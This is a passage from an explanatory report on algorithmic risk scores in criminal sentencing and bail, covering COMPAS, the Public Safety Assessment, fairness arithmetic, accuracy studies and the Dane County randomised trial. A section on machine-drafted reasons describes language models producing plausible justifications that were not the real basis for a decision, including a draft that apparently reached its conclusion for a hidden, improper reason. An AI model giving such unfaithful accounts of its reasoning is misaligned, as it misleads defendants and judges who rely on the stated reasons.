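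Rudin and her colleagues argue that anyone can see what the four-line model does and object to it. They don't recommend that courts adopt it. Much of it is open to objection, including the first rule, which predicts an arrest for every nineteen-year-old man, even one whom the police have never arrested.

### Punishing people for their group

The objection about individual treatment starts from the principle that a judge sentences a person and not a category. A risk score reflects how often people with the same recorded traits reoffended, and some of those traits, such as youth and unemployment, may be no fault of the defendant's. A judge who adds prison time because of the score is therefore punishing him for belonging to a group. The law professor Sonja Starr, the leading proponent of this argument, set it out in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*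 (2014). *Algorithmic Injustice* (Freeman, 2016) quotes a 2014 speech in which Eric Holder, then U.S. Attorney General, warned that sentencing people on their education, socioeconomic background or neighbourhood could worsen unjust disparities.

A COMPAS score depends partly on how other people scored. According to Freeman, its one-to-ten scale ranks a person within a comparison group, which the company built from over 30,000 assessments made in 2004 and 2005 and adjusts for each state. An eight means roughly 70% to 80% of the group scored lower. The same man might get a six instead of an eight if the company compared him with a more dangerous group.

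The questionnaire brings poverty into the risk scores. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, quote a question about how hard the person finds it to get a job above minimum wage. The company's documentation does not give the weight of any one answer, but it lists twelve items on work and education that feed into both the general and the violence score.

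The usual reply is that judges generalise too. A judge who thinks a steady job makes a burglar less likely to reoffend has learned this from other burglars, or just assumes it. In *Pepper*, the Supreme Court likewise thought that Pepper's job, marriage and college courses bore on his likelihood of future crime, which makes sense only if people with those things tend to commit fewer crimes. Mayson similarly argues in the *Yale Law Journal* that removing inputs that correlate with race, or abandoning algorithms altogether, is superficial at best, because the racial inequality comes from prediction itself, which always uses the past to guess the future.

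The reply that judges also generalise refutes the claim that only scores treat people as members of groups, but it doesn't show that a generalisation by either is a good reason for a longer sentence. A judge who assumes that unemployed burglars reoffend can drop the assumption on hearing why a particular defendant lost his job, whereas a formula has no input for that explanation.

### Why youth counts both ways

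Youth is the hardest case for anyone who wants a score to guide punishment. Rudin gives another example of an open model, a points table for the risk of arrest within three years of release. It adds a point for being 18 to 24, subtracts one for being 40 or over, and adds others for past arrests. For someone who gets no points for past arrests, the predicted risk depends entirely on age:

| Age at release | Points | Predicted risk of arrest |
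|---|---|---|
| 18 to 24 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 25 to 39 | 0 | 26.9% |
| 40 or over | −1 | 11.9% |

COMPAS also seems to rely on age. Rudin, Wang and Coker estimated from the Florida data that each year of age up to about 22 lowers the raw violence score nearly three times as much as each year from then to the mid-thirties. They can't confirm this because the formula is secret.

These numbers are defensible as predictions, because younger people do tend to reoffend more and a model that ignored age would be less accurate. But most people think a nineteen-year-old deserves less punishment than a forty-five-year-old for the same burglary. The younger offender is more impulsive, gives in more easily to friends, and has had less time to form a settled character. The U.S. Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), when it barred the death penalty for crimes committed before the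 age of eighteen.

The same fact therefore supports a longer sentence if the judge wants to prevent crime and a shorter one if the judge wants to give the offender what he deserves. Better data can't resolve this conflict between the two aims, because someone has to decide how much each one matters. A risk score reflects only the aim of preventing crime.

In principle, a judge can correct for this by making an allowance for youth, as Virginia's judges seem to have done. But to do this sensibly, the judge needs to know how much youth added to the score. The points table shows that it added one point. With COMPAS, the judge sees "high risk" and can easily attribute it to the defendant's character, when much of it may be due to his youth.

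Indiana's rule that a score can't set the length of a sentence avoids part of the problem, but it doesn't help the young defendant who goes to prison because his score made probation look unsafe.

### Judges without scores

Defenders of risk scores often argue that courts should give judges a formula because like cases should be treated alike. Judges relying on their own impressions don't manage this, they say, while a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts. Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing* notes that the American Law Institute, an influential body of lawyers and judges, approved a draft in 2017 that recognises the value of statistical instruments in sentencing.

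Good evidence supports the claim about judges. *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), by the psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, tested anchoring, the pull of a number on a later estimate even when the number is irrelevant. In one experiment, German legal professionals read about a shoplifting case and rolled a pair of dice to produce the sentencing demand, in months. The researchers had loaded the dice so that they always totalled three or nine. Participants who rolled a three chose an average sentence of about five months, and those who rolled a nine chose nearly eight. Across the paper's experiments, expertise and experience did not reduce the effect. A difference of nearly 50% from a roll of the dice is embarrassing, though the effect could be smaller in a real courtroom, since this was a paper exercise with no lawyers arguing and no defendant facing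 prison.

Real sentences vary between judges as well. The lawyer James Anderson, the economist Jeffrey Kling and the law professor Kate Stith measured this in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (1999). Many federal courts assign cases to judges at random, so over enough cases every judge in a courthouse should get about the same mix of crimes and criminals. If one judge's average sentence is still longer, the difference probably comes from the judge. In 1986 and 1987, the expected gap between two typical judges' average sentences was about 17%, or 4.9 months. This method probably understates how much judges differ, because two judges can have the same average and still disagree about most cases.

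Neither study shows that risk scores are the remedy. Federal sentencing guidelines, which took effect in late 1987, gave judges a common starting range based mainly on the offence and the criminal record. The researchers found that between 1988 and 1993, after this change in procedure, the gap fell to about 11%, or 3.9 months. Critics complained that the range was too rigid, but the guidelines show that a court system can reduce inconsistency without estimating anyone's chance of rearrest.

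A score also standardises only the estimate of risk. Two judges who agree that a burglar has a 40% chance of rearrest can still disagree about whether 40% is alarming and what punishment the burglary deserves. The dice experiment is also a problem for defenders of scores, because a number from one to ten in a presentence report could easily act as an anchor. A score that carries real information about risk is a better anchor than a dice roll, but the judge may still give it too much weight.

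Rudin and her colleagues have the best answer to these doubts. They argue that an unaided judge is also a black box, and that adjusting a statistical model can correct unfairness everywhere at once, while judges are inconsistent and harder to adjust. They also suggest a compromise in which a judge may use facts outside the database only to lower the estimated risk.

How attractive this is depends on how useful the judge's extra information is. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide that information into two kinds. Judges see relevant things that no database records, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, but they also respond to noise, such as their own tiredness or the defendant's manner in court, which is little or no guide to risk. A formula excludes both, which improves predictions if the noise harms them more than the extra knowledge helps.

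The evidence of inconsistency in sentencing strongly supports doing something about it, but is a fairly weak argument for any particular tool. The argument for a tool is stronger before trial, where the judge's decision is mostly about risk.

### Reasons that a machine drafted

Language models raise a different objection because they can write the explanation itself. Reasoned judgment requires the stated reasons to be the ones on which the judge decided, but a language model can produce plausible reasons whether or not any judge considered them. If the judge signs that text, the defendant gets an explanation that was not the basis for the sentence. A machine-drafted explanation therefore does not satisfy the duty to give reasons.

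One reply is that law clerks have drafted judges' opinions for generations, and few people think those opinions lack judicial reasoning. The federal appeals court for New York even lets a judge adopt the presentence report as the explanation for a sentence. If judges had to think of every reason themselves, they could not accept a lawyer's argument either.

This reply is right about authorship, because a reason becomes the judge's own when the judge tests and accepts it, whoever wrote it. Suppose a draft says that a burglar's long record outweighs his recent employment. The judge can check the record, ask whether two more years of work would have changed the answer, and delete the statement if it isn't the deciding reason. A judge who just reads the draft, finds nothing jarring and signs it has established only that the text is plausible. Federal judges have already had to withdraw orders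 that staff prepared with AI.

The same distinction applies to clerks' drafts, and some judges no doubt sign those too quickly. But a clerk offers some protection that a language model may not. The judge has usually told the clerk the outcome and some of the reasons, and can ask the clerk to explain a paragraph. A conscientious clerk who can't make the reasons support the result will say so, which is sometimes how a judge discovers that the result is wrong. A language model asked to justify a three-year sentence may well do so smoothly, and might have justified a five-year one just as smoothly.

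In *Judging AI* (2025), a federal trial judge in Texas describes testing an AI document tool on a civil voting-law case he had tried, which had roughly 80 witnesses and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. After publishing his own rulings on some of the claims, he asked the tool to draft an opinion on one of them. Only two or three of the twelve pages it produced were relevant. The two sides had disagreed about which legal test applied, and the draft used the same test as the judge. He suspected that this was only because the plaintiffs, who favoured that test, had filed more briefs.

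If he was right, the draft reached a correct answer for a reason that no court could accept, and its text would not have revealed that reason. He was in a good position to notice because he had already done the work himself. The irrelevant pages are weak evidence of what a current assistant can do, because the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is now well out of date and the tool had no legal database. The hidden reason is more worrying, and better writing could make the problem worse, because a judge has less reason to test a draft that looks right.

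The Texas judge does not use AI to draft the orders he files. He warns that a judge can become anchored to a machine's answer, but he thinks these tools are useful for checking a completed draft. When he compared the software with his own staff, the results were mixed. The software took seconds to describe the process for voting from a car, drawing on several witnesses, while an intern summarised the testimony of one. The judge found the intern's version more focused and better suited to going straight into an opinion.

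His suggestion puts the decision before the machine's text, which seems the right order for sentencing too. A judge who has settled on three years and knows why can compare a draft with those reasons. If the judge reads the draft first, it may be hard to say afterwards which reasons were the judge's own and which came from the draft.

### Facts that would change the arguments

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how far to punish someone for crimes he hasn't committed yet. Others depend on facts:

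- Do open models predict as well as secret ones outside Broward County? When defence lawyers do get the weights, how often do they get a score corrected or a sentence changed?
- How much of a typical score comes from age, work and education? Do judges who see a score pay less attention to the defendant's own circumstances, and do they allow for youth?
- Do judges with scores agree with one another more than judges without them? When they depart from a score, are they usually responding to something relevant or to noise?
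- How often do judges change a machine's draft, and how many errors do they catch? Do they usually decide before they read it?

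## How accurate and even-handed risk scores are

Much of the argument over risk scores is about how well they predict and whether they make the same mistakes about everyone. Researchers have studied both questions for decades. Their results are easier to follow once you know how a tool turns a person's record into a number. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is the best example because its weights are public, although it is used for pretrial decisions, not sentencing.

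### From a record to a number

Police have arrested Adam Cole, an invented 21-year-old defendant, for stealing a car. He already had a shoplifting charge pending and one earlier misdemeanor conviction, for which he got probation, and he missed a court date last year. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from an organisation that helps courts use the tool, lists every weight the tool uses. The tool gives three separate results, and a dash in the table means a fact does not count towards that result.

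| Fact about Cole | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is not violent | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No felony conviction | – | 0 | – |
| No violent conviction | – | 0 | 0 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| No older missed court date | 0 | – | – |
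| No past sentence to jail or prison | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Result** | **4 out of 6** | **5 out of 6** | **No flag** |

The guide converts the first two totals to a scale from one to six. The third becomes a yes-or-no "violence flag", which is "yes" at four points or more. A juvenile record would not affect these results, because the tool uses only adult criminal history, according to Utah State Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018).

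The pending charge adds more to Cole's new-arrest score than any other factor, although no court has convicted him of it. If the prosecutor had dropped the shoplifting case before the assessment, his new-arrest total would fall from seven to four and his score from five to three. His failure-to-appear score would stay at four, because totals of three and four points both convert to a score of four. A defence lawyer can work this out in a few minutes, which Loomis's lawyer could not do with COMPAS. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires courts to print the result for each of the nine factors on the report. It also forbids staff to calculate scores by hand, to avoid arithmetic errors.

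To turn a score of five out of six into a probability, researchers have to follow a group of people who scored five and count how many the police arrest again. The U.S. Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance explains in *What Is Risk Assessment* that a 60% risk estimate means 60% of the people with that score reoffended in the study that tested the tool. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Research Summary* (2021) reports that the PSA's designers built it on about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions and tested it on another 500,000 from elsewhere.

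### How well the scores rank people

Most studies of accuracy report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the tool gave a randomly chosen person who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool has an AUC of 1.

*Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial instruments. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. The main review for sentencing is *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022), which looked for studies of 11 common tools and found 36, covering nearly 600,000 people. In the 16 studies that had more than 500 people and did not involve a tool's developers, the AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Six of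 these 16 studies tested the LSI-R, with AUCs from 0.58 to 0.69.

Two reviews describe fairly similar numbers in very different words. Desmarais and colleagues call the predictive validity of pretrial tools typically "good to excellent", while Fazel and colleagues call the performance of sentencing tools "poor to moderate". Researchers have no agreed scale for these labels, so the numbers are a better guide. Given 100 pairs of people, each with one who reoffended and one who did not, a tool with an AUC of 0.65 gives the reoffender the higher score in about 65 pairs. That is clearly better than a coin toss, but it leaves a lot of mistakes for a tool that can affect a prison sentence.

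The evidence is also weaker than a total sample of 600,000 people suggests. Fazel and colleagues found no eligible studies of two of the 11 tools, including Virginia's nonviolent offender instrument. Only the developers had tested two others. COMPAS had a single large independent study, of about 25,000 parolees. Small studies and studies by a tool's own developers tended to report higher AUCs, which is a good reason to discount their results. The reviewers also rated 14 of the 16 large independent studies as having a high risk of bias. One common problem was that researchers could see arrests in only one state, so a person who moved away and committed a crime elsewhere was counted as not having reoffended.

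This last criticism may be a little harsh, because the reviewers' checklist comes from medicine and they acknowledge that it may be too strict for crime research. In the tools' favour, most studies that collected their data before sentencing, the setting closest to a sentencing judge's, reported AUCs of 0.70 or higher.

A tool that ranks people well on average can still do badly in a particular place. Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) tested the PSA in that South Dakota county. The new-arrest score did a fair job of separating higher-risk people from lower-risk people, but the failure-to-appear score did a poor job. Both scores worked better for white people than for Native Americans. Jeffrey Ewert raised a similar concern in Canada. Desmarais and colleagues found that pretrial tools usually predicted about equally well across racial groups,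 though in three comparisons they did notably worse for defendants of colour.

### Why a judge needs calibration more

A judge can learn very little about an individual defendant from an AUC, which measures how often a tool scores a reoffender above a non-reoffender. A judge sentencing a burglar wants to know whether the burglar's chance of reoffending is closer to 10% or 60%.

Calibration is the match between predicted and observed rates. If a tool is well calibrated, about 30% of the people to whom it gives a 30% risk go on to reoffend. A tool can rank people well and still be badly calibrated. Suppose that three groups of burglars reoffend at rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, and a tool reports 50%, 60% and 70%. The order is right, so the AUC is the same as if the tool had reported the true rates. But a judge who believed the numbers might well imprison people who could safely have been given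 probation. Fazel and colleagues note that people labelled "high risk" could have an actual reoffending rate of 30% or 70%, and a reader could not tell which from the AUC.

Calibration isn't enough on its own either. A tool that gave every defendant the average reoffending rate would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling them apart. A judge needs to know both how well a tool is calibrated and how well it separates higher-risk from lower-risk defendants, but researchers usually publish only one of these measures. Of the 36 studies in the review, two reported calibration, both for Static-99, a tool for sex offenders. In one, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there actually were. In the other, the ratio was 1.3, but there were too few cases to rule out that the tool was about right. So the reviewers found no study of the LSI-R or COMPAS that reported whether predicted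 risks matched actual reoffending rates.

The most serious gap in the evidence on accuracy seems to be whether predicted risks match actual reoffending rates. This bears directly on the rule in *Townsend* against sentencing on false information. A presentence report that puts a man's risk at 60% when people like him reoffend 30% of the time is wrong about something important, even if every entry on the form is correct. Agencies could check for such errors fairly easily, because they hold both the scores and the arrest records. They would have to keep checking, since a tool that was well calibrated in one state can overstate the risk in another with less crime.

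### Arrests as a stand-in for crime

Nearly all these studies count arrests or convictions, because nobody has a record of who committed a crime. Some people offend without the police catching them, and the police sometimes arrest people who did nothing. Even failure to appear depends partly on officials. The PSA counts a missed hearing only if the court responded with a warrant or something similar, so a lenient court records fewer failures to appear.

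Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, collect evidence that arrests miss a larger share of crime in some groups than in others. Arrests would still be a usable measure if that share were the same in every group. The evidence is clearest for drugs, because surveys also count drug users the police haven't caught. In one comparison the paper cites, black people made up 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users.

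The researchers Michael Zanger-Tishler, Julian Nyarko and Sharad Goel argue that taking account of a person's neighbourhood can make a risk score a worse guide to crime. Suppose two men have two past arrests each, but one lives where the police patrol heavily. Because the police catch more of what goes on there, his arrests probably represent fewer crimes than the other man's. He is also more likely to be arrested for any crime he commits in future. A formula that included his neighbourhood would therefore raise his score, correctly predicting a higher chance of arrest but wrongly suggesting that he is more likely to commit a crime.

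Validation studies check predicted arrests against actual arrests, so they can't detect errors that come from using arrests to measure crime. A tool could have an AUC of 1 and perfect calibration and still overstate how much crime the residents of heavily policed areas commit.

One remedy would be to predict only violent crime, which judges worry about most. Arrests for violence may also depend less on where police are looking, but they are fairly rare, so there is less data to build a tool from. Of the people COMPAS flagged as likely to commit a violent crime, only 20% did so within two years, according to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016).

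### ProPublica against Northpointe

That figure comes from the most famous study of a risk score. Larson and colleagues, who worked for ProPublica, obtained COMPAS scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them the police arrested again over the next two years. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. Then they compared the mistakes that COMPAS had made about black and white defendants:

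| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended, but had a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Share of people with a medium or high score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

The first row gives the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool had flagged as risky. This rate was nearly twice as high for black defendants as for white defendants. White reoffenders were much more likely than black reoffenders to have received a low score. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants.

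Northpointe's researchers defended COMPAS by pointing to the third row. They considered a tool fair if a given score means the same thing for everyone who receives it. Flagged black defendants were about as likely to reoffend as flagged white defendants, so a judge had no reason to interpret a high score differently based on race.

ProPublica's data also contained a mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) showed that the journalists had applied their two-year cutoff to people who did not reoffend but not to people who did. Defendants who had been free for less than two years therefore stayed in the data only if the police had already arrested them again. This raised the apparent reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. It barely affected the false positive rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. However, the percentages in the third row are probably too high,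 which makes COMPAS look more accurate than it was.

### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica and Northpointe both described the data correctly. When two groups reoffend at different rates, it is arithmetically impossible for an imperfect tool to meet both of their standards of fairness.

A hypothetical tool scores two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 50% reoffend, and in group B, 30% do. The tool works equally well in both groups, in that it flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend.

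| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags (60%) | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone the tool flags | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged people who do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| All people who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% | 120 ÷ 700 = 17% |

A harmless person in group A is more than twice as likely to get a flag as a harmless person in group B, although nobody designed the tool to treat the groups differently. The same thing happens with other numbers. Call the group's reoffending rate p, the share of reoffenders the tool flags s, and the share of flagged people who reoffend v. Then:

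false positive rate = s × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p)

If s and v are the same in both groups, only the last term can differ. It equals 1 for group A and 3/7 for group B. The false positive rates can then match only if the groups reoffend at the same rate, the tool never flags anyone wrongly, or it never flags a reoffender. The figures in the table imply that about 52% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in ProPublica's data reoffended, so some conflict of this kind was unavoidable. By December 2016, ProPublica itself had reported that researchers considered the bias mathematically inevitable.

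A court could equalise the false positive rates by setting a higher cutoff for group A. But then two defendants with the same estimated risk would get different labels because of their group. If the groups are races, the different cutoffs would present the equal protection question that nobody raised in *Loomis*.

Northpointe's measure seems more useful to a judge reading one defendant's score. If "high risk" meant 60% for white defendants and 40% for black ones, the judge would have to adjust for race to read it correctly. ProPublica's measure concerns who is harmed by the mistakes, and its results are troubling because people who would not have reoffended are more likely to be treated as dangerous if they belong to a group with more arrests. The same arithmetic applies to a judge who predicts by instinct, which supports Mayson's point that abandoning algorithms wouldn't solve the problem.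 Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar whom Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote, concludes that anyone troubled by the gap should question restricting liberty on the basis of risk at all.

### The cost of making a tool fairer

The arithmetic starts from the two groups' reoffending rates, but in practice these are arrest rates. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap between the groups reflects policing rather than behaviour. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai build their case on this in an August 2026 article. Critics say fairness adjustments make predictions less accurate and so lead to more crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that a model adjusted for fairness may be worse at predicting arrests without being worse at predicting crime.

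The logic is sound as long as the adjustment is no bigger than the bias in the arrest data. The article acknowledges that the adjustment could overcorrect. Checking this would require data on how much crime each group really commits, which the article doesn't have.

The paper's experiments are less convincing than its argument. It found that black people got risk scores 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people. The paper says it held criminal history constant, but its published list of variables contains no past arrests or convictions, so some of the gap may just reflect longer records. It also found that an ordinary statistical model widened the racial gap in its training data by about 21%. But that model was trained to reproduce COMPAS's high and low ratings, so the result shows that an imitation of COMPAS exaggerated the gap in COMPAS's ratings, not that COMPAS exaggerated the bias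 in arrests.

The model was then adjusted to rate black people low risk as often as everyone else, which reduced its accuracy by 31% for black people and by 4.5% for others. The counts in the article's appendix imply that the adjusted model put about 98% of people in the same category. It treated the groups equally mainly because it hardly distinguished between individuals.

A milder adjustment, which aimed at equal error rates, gives the argument better support. The article's counts, based on records of who reoffended, imply that this adjustment lowered accuracy by about one percentage point or less, but the mix of errors changed a great deal. On the reading of the counts used in the article's conclusion, the share of black people who did not reoffend but whom the model rated high risk fell from 27% to 8%, while the share of black reoffenders whom it rated low risk rose from 24% to 51%.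 (Elsewhere, the article defines its error terms the other way round.) Critics would object that making the scores fairer meant missing more reoffenders. The strength of that objection depends on how many of the arrests reflected real crimes, and on how many missed reoffenders one would accept to spare a harmless person a high score.

### Judges against algorithms

A flawed tool might still be an improvement if judges' own predictions are less accurate. Fazel and colleagues note that earlier research generally found statistical tools more accurate than unstructured human judgment. Comparing the two fairly is difficult.

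*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), by the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, tested COMPAS against people recruited online. The participants read short descriptions of Broward County defendants and guessed whether each would be arrested again within two years. Their pooled guesses were right about 67% of the time, compared with about 65% for COMPAS. A formula that used only age and the number of past convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

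This reflects poorly on a commercial product, but it is not good evidence that people predict as well as formulas, because participants learned after each guess whether they had been right. When Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020, people did worse than the algorithm without that feedback. Judges are more like the people without feedback, since a judge who sends a burglar to prison for three years never finds out what the burglar would have done on probation. Desmarais and her co-authors cite the 2020 study in defending pretrial tools.

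In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues used bail decisions from New York City to compare an algorithm with judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that the algorithm, unlike the PSA's points table, built a long series of decision trees, each of which corrected the errors of the ones before. Kleinberg and his colleagues estimated that following the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without more crime.

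"Crime" in that summary mostly means missed court dates. R Street Institute's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes* gives expected reductions of 24.7% in failures to appear and 11.1% in rearrests. These figures come from simulations in which the algorithm decides. In practice, judges can ignore the algorithm, as judges in Virginia often did with theirs. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, following the score alone would have led to worse decisions than the judges made.

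Any study that compares an algorithm with judges faces the selective labels problem, because researchers see how defendants behave only if a judge released them. Suppose an algorithm would have released a man whom the judge jailed. He had no chance to miss his court date, so nobody can say whether the judge or the algorithm was right. Researchers could assume that he would have behaved like released defendants with the same record. But the judge may have jailed him for something missing from the database, such as a threat he made in court, in which case he was riskier than those defendants.

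Nobody can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. Cases in New York are assigned to judges more or less at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. If a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 people and a strict judge releases 80, the researchers can have the algorithm pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, then check how the remaining 80 behaved. Those outcomes are known because the lenient judge released all of them. If they missed fewer court dates than the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge. The algorithm did better in this test. However, the test can only assess jailing more people, not releasing more, and the study's main estimates still depend on assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved.

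The other difficulty, known as the omitted payoff problem, is that judges pursue aims that the researchers leave out. A judge may release a woman who is quite likely to miss a hearing because she is the only carer for two children and the charge is trivial. A study that counts only missed hearings would treat this as a mistake, even though the judge may have predicted the risk correctly and decided it was worth taking. The New York researchers checked other outcomes and found that their algorithm could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities in jailing. This makes it less likely that judges were accepting more missed hearings to improve one of those outcomes, but it doesn't rule out aims that nobody recorded.

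The economist Ashesh Rambachan tackled the same problem in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024) without assuming he knew what judges wanted. He tested whether accurate predictions and some consistent set of priorities could explain a judge's decisions. If they can't, the judge must be getting the risks wrong. In New York's bail courts, at least 20% of judges failed this test. He also estimated that letting an algorithm decide the kinds of case those judges got wrong would improve on their decisions.

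Twenty per cent is a minimum, so the other judges may not have predicted well either. The figure is stronger evidence of error than a list of releases that turned out badly, but it supports a more limited use of algorithms than replacing all of judges' predictions.

Both problems are worse at sentencing, where risk is only one of the judge's concerns. A prison term can keep an offender from committing crimes outside for years, and the experience may make him more or less likely to reoffend afterwards. The New York studies therefore give fair reason to think algorithms could improve some bail decisions, but they can't show that a judge who follows COMPAS would choose better sentences.

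## Experiments on whether risk scores change decisions

A risk score, whether accurate or biased, can help or harm a defendant only if the judge takes it into account. To test whether judges do, researchers randomly choose which decision-makers see the score. If the two groups decide differently, the cause is either the score or chance. Some experiments use written cases and others use real defendants.

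### Written cases

Most participants in the written experiments were not judges. For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen recruited lay people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks. The participants read descriptions of defendants and estimated how likely each was to miss court or get arrested before trial. Those who saw a risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they judged their own accuracy poorly. Seeing the score also led to higher risk estimates for black defendants and lower ones for white defendants. A tool could therefore pass every fairness test in the previous section and still widen a racial gap once people use it.

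In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (2019), Nina Grgić-Hlača, Christoph Engel and Krishna Gummadi also tested lay people, asking them to predict whether defendants would reoffend, with or without a machine's advice. The advice had a small effect, mostly making participants more likely to predict that a defendant would not reoffend. Participants followed it more when the researchers paid them to follow it, but not when they earned money for correct answers or were told after each case whether the defendant had reoffended. This is some evidence that people don't accept whatever a computer tells them, at least when they have no experience of the work and little depends on their answers.

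Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan (2020) had 340 judges each read about a convicted defendant and choose a sentence. The researchers varied whether the defendant was relatively poor or better off, and whether the judge saw risk information. Judges who saw the risk information were less likely to imprison the better-off defendant and more likely to imprison the poor one.

One explanation is that growing up poor, like being young, can make a defendant seem both less to blame and more likely to reoffend, and a risk score may draw a judge's attention to the second. If so, the Wisconsin court in *Loomis* was too optimistic when it treated a score as one more piece of information, because a score can also change how a judge interprets the rest. However, the judges in this experiment worked from written cases, without hearing lawyers or seeing a defendant, and their decisions had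 no real consequences.

### The Dane County trial

The best evidence on real defendants comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. In 2017 the county started using the PSA, the pretrial tool that scored Adam Cole, and a month later it began a randomised trial with the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) believed it was the first real-world randomised trial of how a risk score affects judges' decisions in criminal justice.

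The experiment took place at the first hearing after an arrest. In Dane County, a judicial officer called a commissioner runs this hearing and chooses between a signature bond and cash bail. With a signature bond, the defendant promises to come back and pays nothing. With cash bail, the defendant must deposit money to be released. The commissioner can also attach conditions such as monitoring.

Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but handed over a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. The numbers ran in sequence and prosecutors could not see which one came next, so nobody could steer a particular defendant into one group. The printout gave the scores, the age and criminal history used to calculate them, and a recommendation on release. The recommendation came from a separate local formula, which combined the scores with the county's policies and resources.

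The judicial officer had plenty of information besides the printout. Every case included a police officer's sworn statement about the arrest. The defence lawyer sometimes described the defendant's job, family and time in the area, and the prosecutor sometimes added details about the arrest or the criminal record. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) explain in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that the lawyers on both sides also received the printout. The trial therefore measured the effect of having a score in the courtroom, including the effect of anything the lawyers did with it.

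It is unclear how many people made the decisions. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, state that the data Imai and colleagues analysed came from only one judge. Griffin and colleagues, in their 2024 summary of the whole trial, refer to "Commissioners" in the plural but give no number. The detailed results below are best read as a careful study of one officer.

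The county randomised cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. An interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), covered 2,262 arrests from the first twelve months. The statisticians then kept only each person's first arrest, which left 1,891 cases, 948 with the printout and 943 without.

### Agreement and influence

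In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared the officer's decisions in these cases with the tool's recommendations. They could do this even for cases without a printout, because staff had calculated a recommendation for everybody.

| Recommendation and decision | Officer did not see the printout | Officer saw the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 | 543 |
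| Both cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Tool signature bond, officer cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Tool cash bail, officer signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| **Agreement** | **69.9%** | **75.5%** |

The officer's decisions matched the tool's recommendation 70% of the time even when the officer had not seen it. Someone who looked only at the right-hand column might miss this and report that the officer followed the tool three times out of four.

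Chance alone could produce much of that 70% agreement. The officer gave signature bonds in about 75% of the cases without a printout, and the tool recommended them in about 64%. Two people deciding at random at those rates would agree about 57% of the time. The rest of the agreement presumably arose because the officer and the tool were responding to the same facts, such as a defendant's history of missed court dates.

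The printout's influence is the difference between the two columns, about 5.6 percentage points. Because each group had fewer than a thousand cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 10 points. If the printout never led the officer to reject a recommendation they would otherwise have followed, it changed roughly one in five of the decisions on which the officer would otherwise have disagreed with the tool.

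The officer departed from the recommendation in about a quarter of the cases with a printout. This doesn't show independence from the printouts, because an officer who never looked at them would have departed from the recommendation even more often. Only a comparison group can show what a judge would have done without the score, so how often judges follow the score doesn't by itself prove either automation bias or independent thought.

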